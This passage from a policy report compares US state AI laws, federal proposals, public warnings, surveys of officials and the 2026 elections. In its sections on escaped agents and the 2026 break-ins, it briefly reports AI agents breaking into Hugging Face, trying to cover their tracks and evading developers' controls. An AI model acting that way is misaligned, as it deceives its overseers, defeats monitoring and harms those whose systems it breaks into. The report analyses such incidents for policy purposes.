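New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's final definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois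 enacted SB 315 in July. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

The number 50 resulted from bargaining. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists 100 deaths for New York's original law. California's legislature gave no reason for choosing 50 in the findings that open SB 53. The law requires a state department to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

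Companies influenced the laws too. A later California Assembly analysis reports that legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits from SB 53 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers, urged by industry lobbyists, were seeking a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, SB 315, and OpenAI argued for focusing on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Anthropic, the non-profit Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans all contributed to its amendments.

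The companies didn't get everything they wanted. Illinois kept the audits even though a coalition of start-ups and the trade group TechNet objected to them. But a shared definition saves large companies from complying with several, and it concentrates their duties on events that have not yet happened. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that such modest standards could either lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm.

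### A law about one kind of product

California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

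Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has applied since 1 January 2026.

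### The six harms under these laws

The table shows how the laws apply to the six harms from the report's opening example. The three states' frontier laws appear together because they share a definition.

| Harm | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan decision | High-risk rules from December 2027 | No | No |
| Deepfake | Sexual images banned, others labelled | No | No |
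| Job lost to automation | No | No | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Only through duties on developers of the most capable models | Only if very large and without human oversight | No |
| Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, and a ban on exploiting people's age may apply | No | Yes |
| Escaped agent | Only through duties on developers of the most capable models | Only if the potential harm is very large | No |

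None of these laws covers job losses. The EU's high-risk rules on employment apply to software that hires, assesses or dismisses people, but they do not stop an employer from replacing a worker with a machine. Yet jobs ranked first in the American test of campaign messages, and most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Victims may still have legal protection where the table shows a gap. Massachusetts used ordinary consumer and fair-lending law against Earnest, and hacking is a crime with or without AI. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and bills on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe.

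The escaped agent is the hardest case. All three state laws list evading control as a danger, but the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and no one has reported losses near $1 billion. SB 53 also counts some smaller events as critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents at Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks, so OpenAI might have had to report the incident. But the rule applies only if the model deceived OpenAI itself, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Each of these conditions is open to dispute.

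### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

Three episodes show how far public warnings have influenced governments. The first began on 30 May 2023, when the one-sentence extinction statement appeared. Eight days later the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

In a speech the week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in full, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

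The government was already interested, however. In April it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on powerful AI models. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss risks that, according to their joint statement, ranged from disinformation to existential threats. All three executives signed the extinction statement the following week. Sunak had heard the warning privately from some of its signatories before the press reported it, so the effect of the coverage is very hard to separate from that of the meeting.

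The summit produced a non-binding declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. It attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and problems of control, the same two causes that California later wrote into SB 53.

President Biden's executive order, issued the same week as the British summit, covered present harms as well as safety tests. The American and British governments had heard much the same warnings but grouped the dangers differently, so the warnings alone cannot explain the summit's agenda.

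### Teenagers' deaths and the chatbot law

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after forming an intense relationship with a companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it that October, and the case was widely reported. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025.

Here officials cited the coverage openly. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, justifies the bill with "stories of disastrous outcomes" in the media and tells Setzer's story at length. Garcia appeared at a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings. In August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. The Assembly passed the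 bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3 the next day.

The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) describes the law as a response to such deaths, and the dates mostly support that. Padilla introduced the bill three months after the reports of Garcia's lawsuit, and its central duty, a suicide protocol, addresses the harm in those reports. Raine's death cannot explain the bill's origin, because the story broke seven months after the bill was introduced, but it may have enlarged the majorities that passed it.

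Press coverage was only one influence on the bill. Garcia's testimony would have carried weight even if no newspaper had written about her son. Academics also backed the bill, including Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who compared companion chatbots to addictive social media. According to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025), some technology groups and some child protection groups opposed it.

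The choice between remedies also depended on more than the stories. SB 243 and AB 1064 both responded to the same public alarm, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first and vetoed the second on the same day. AB 1064 was stricter, and he feared it could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The law does not guarantee this, because it only requires a protocol, and the extra protections for minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age. It also does not require testing before release or an independent audit. Trippenbach and colleagues feared that campaigns about children would lead to this kind of limited outcome.

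### The break-ins of 2026 and the proposals that followed

Proposals in Congress followed the Hugging Face break-in almost at once. On 23 July 2026, members of the House unveiled a bipartisan bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the break-in. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor from California, said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", and the Department of Homeland Security would give the shutdown orders, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Axios's explainer did not list kill switches among its remedies until September, after the legislators had proposed them.

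More proposals came after the insiders' warnings of September:

- In mid-September the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
- On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
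- Later that month a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The liability bill would fill a gap in the state laws by covering break-ins of any size. Hawley had held a hearing on "rogue" agents the day before, but his bill would punish people and companies.

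Some of these ideas were older than the break-ins. Hawley and Blumenthal had published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023 and introduced a bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025. A kill-switch bill was ready in the month of the incident and may have been drafted before it. The break-ins probably gave legislators an occasion to act and an example to cite, more than a new policy.

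Anthropic's proposal also fits this description. In October Politico reported that the company had quietly given members of Congress a draft federal bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws. A company spokesperson said Anthropic had advocated these proposals since June, the month before the Hugging Face break-in.

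The bill that did become law, Illinois's SB 315, first appeared publicly on 13 May and passed the state Senate that month, so the break-ins cannot have inspired it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, he blamed the lack of a federal law on "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. In October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported another obstacle, that Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

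### How local officials saw the dangers

Officials also have their own views of which AI dangers matter. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The results are now dated, but few surveys have asked officeholders such a wide range of questions.

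The officials mostly expected harms to society by 2050. Increased surveillance was the most widely expected (83%), followed by misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), political polarisation (59%) and threats to American democracy (53%), while 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their community. These percentages show how many officials expected each effect, not how they would prioritise them. About a fifth said they did not know how AI would affect bias and discrimination.

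The most popular policies matched the worries fairly well. Stricter data-privacy rules had 80% support, retraining for workers 76%, and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair 72%. A majority opposed a universal basic income.

Support for regulating AI among the surveyed officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between or during the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues could not tell which of the year's events caused the change, and Pew's figures for the public have the same limitation. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that many would rely on whoever offered them advice.

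Newer evidence on members of Congress covers their positions rather than their fears. *Newsweek* rated every sitting member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

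### AI in the November 2026 elections

Data centres were also the AI issue that voters noticed. On 3 November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned on hard-line opposition to data centres (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*).

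Whether AI decided many votes is much less clear. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The same respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on industries including AI companies, data centres, health insurers and drug companies. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from exit polls in which most voters called data centres a top issue.

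CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This is compatible with Cygnal's figure, which compares AI with other issues, because voters in the exit polls could call data centres a major factor without ranking them first. Most Republicans in the exit polls did not want a data centre near them, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

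*Newsweek* found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had booster scores. That proves little without knowing what share of winning Republicans also had them, since the party's average score on data centres was already on the booster side. Campaigns also tied data centres to other grievances. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews, who unseated a Republican senator, used her "Data Center Darline" advertisements to accuse the incumbent of neglecting the cost of living.

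Candidates backed by the industry did badly in close races. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the elections and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Some of those losses were the crypto industry's. Sledge (2026) analyzed campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost.

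The AI groups concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Bores lost in June, but he thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

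Voters' hostility to data centres gives legislators a reason to act on electricity bills and planning permission, which none of the laws in the six-harm table were written to address. It gives them much less reason to revisit the definition of catastrophic risk. That leaves AI companies, safety groups and state officials to settle that definition among themselves, as they did in Illinois.
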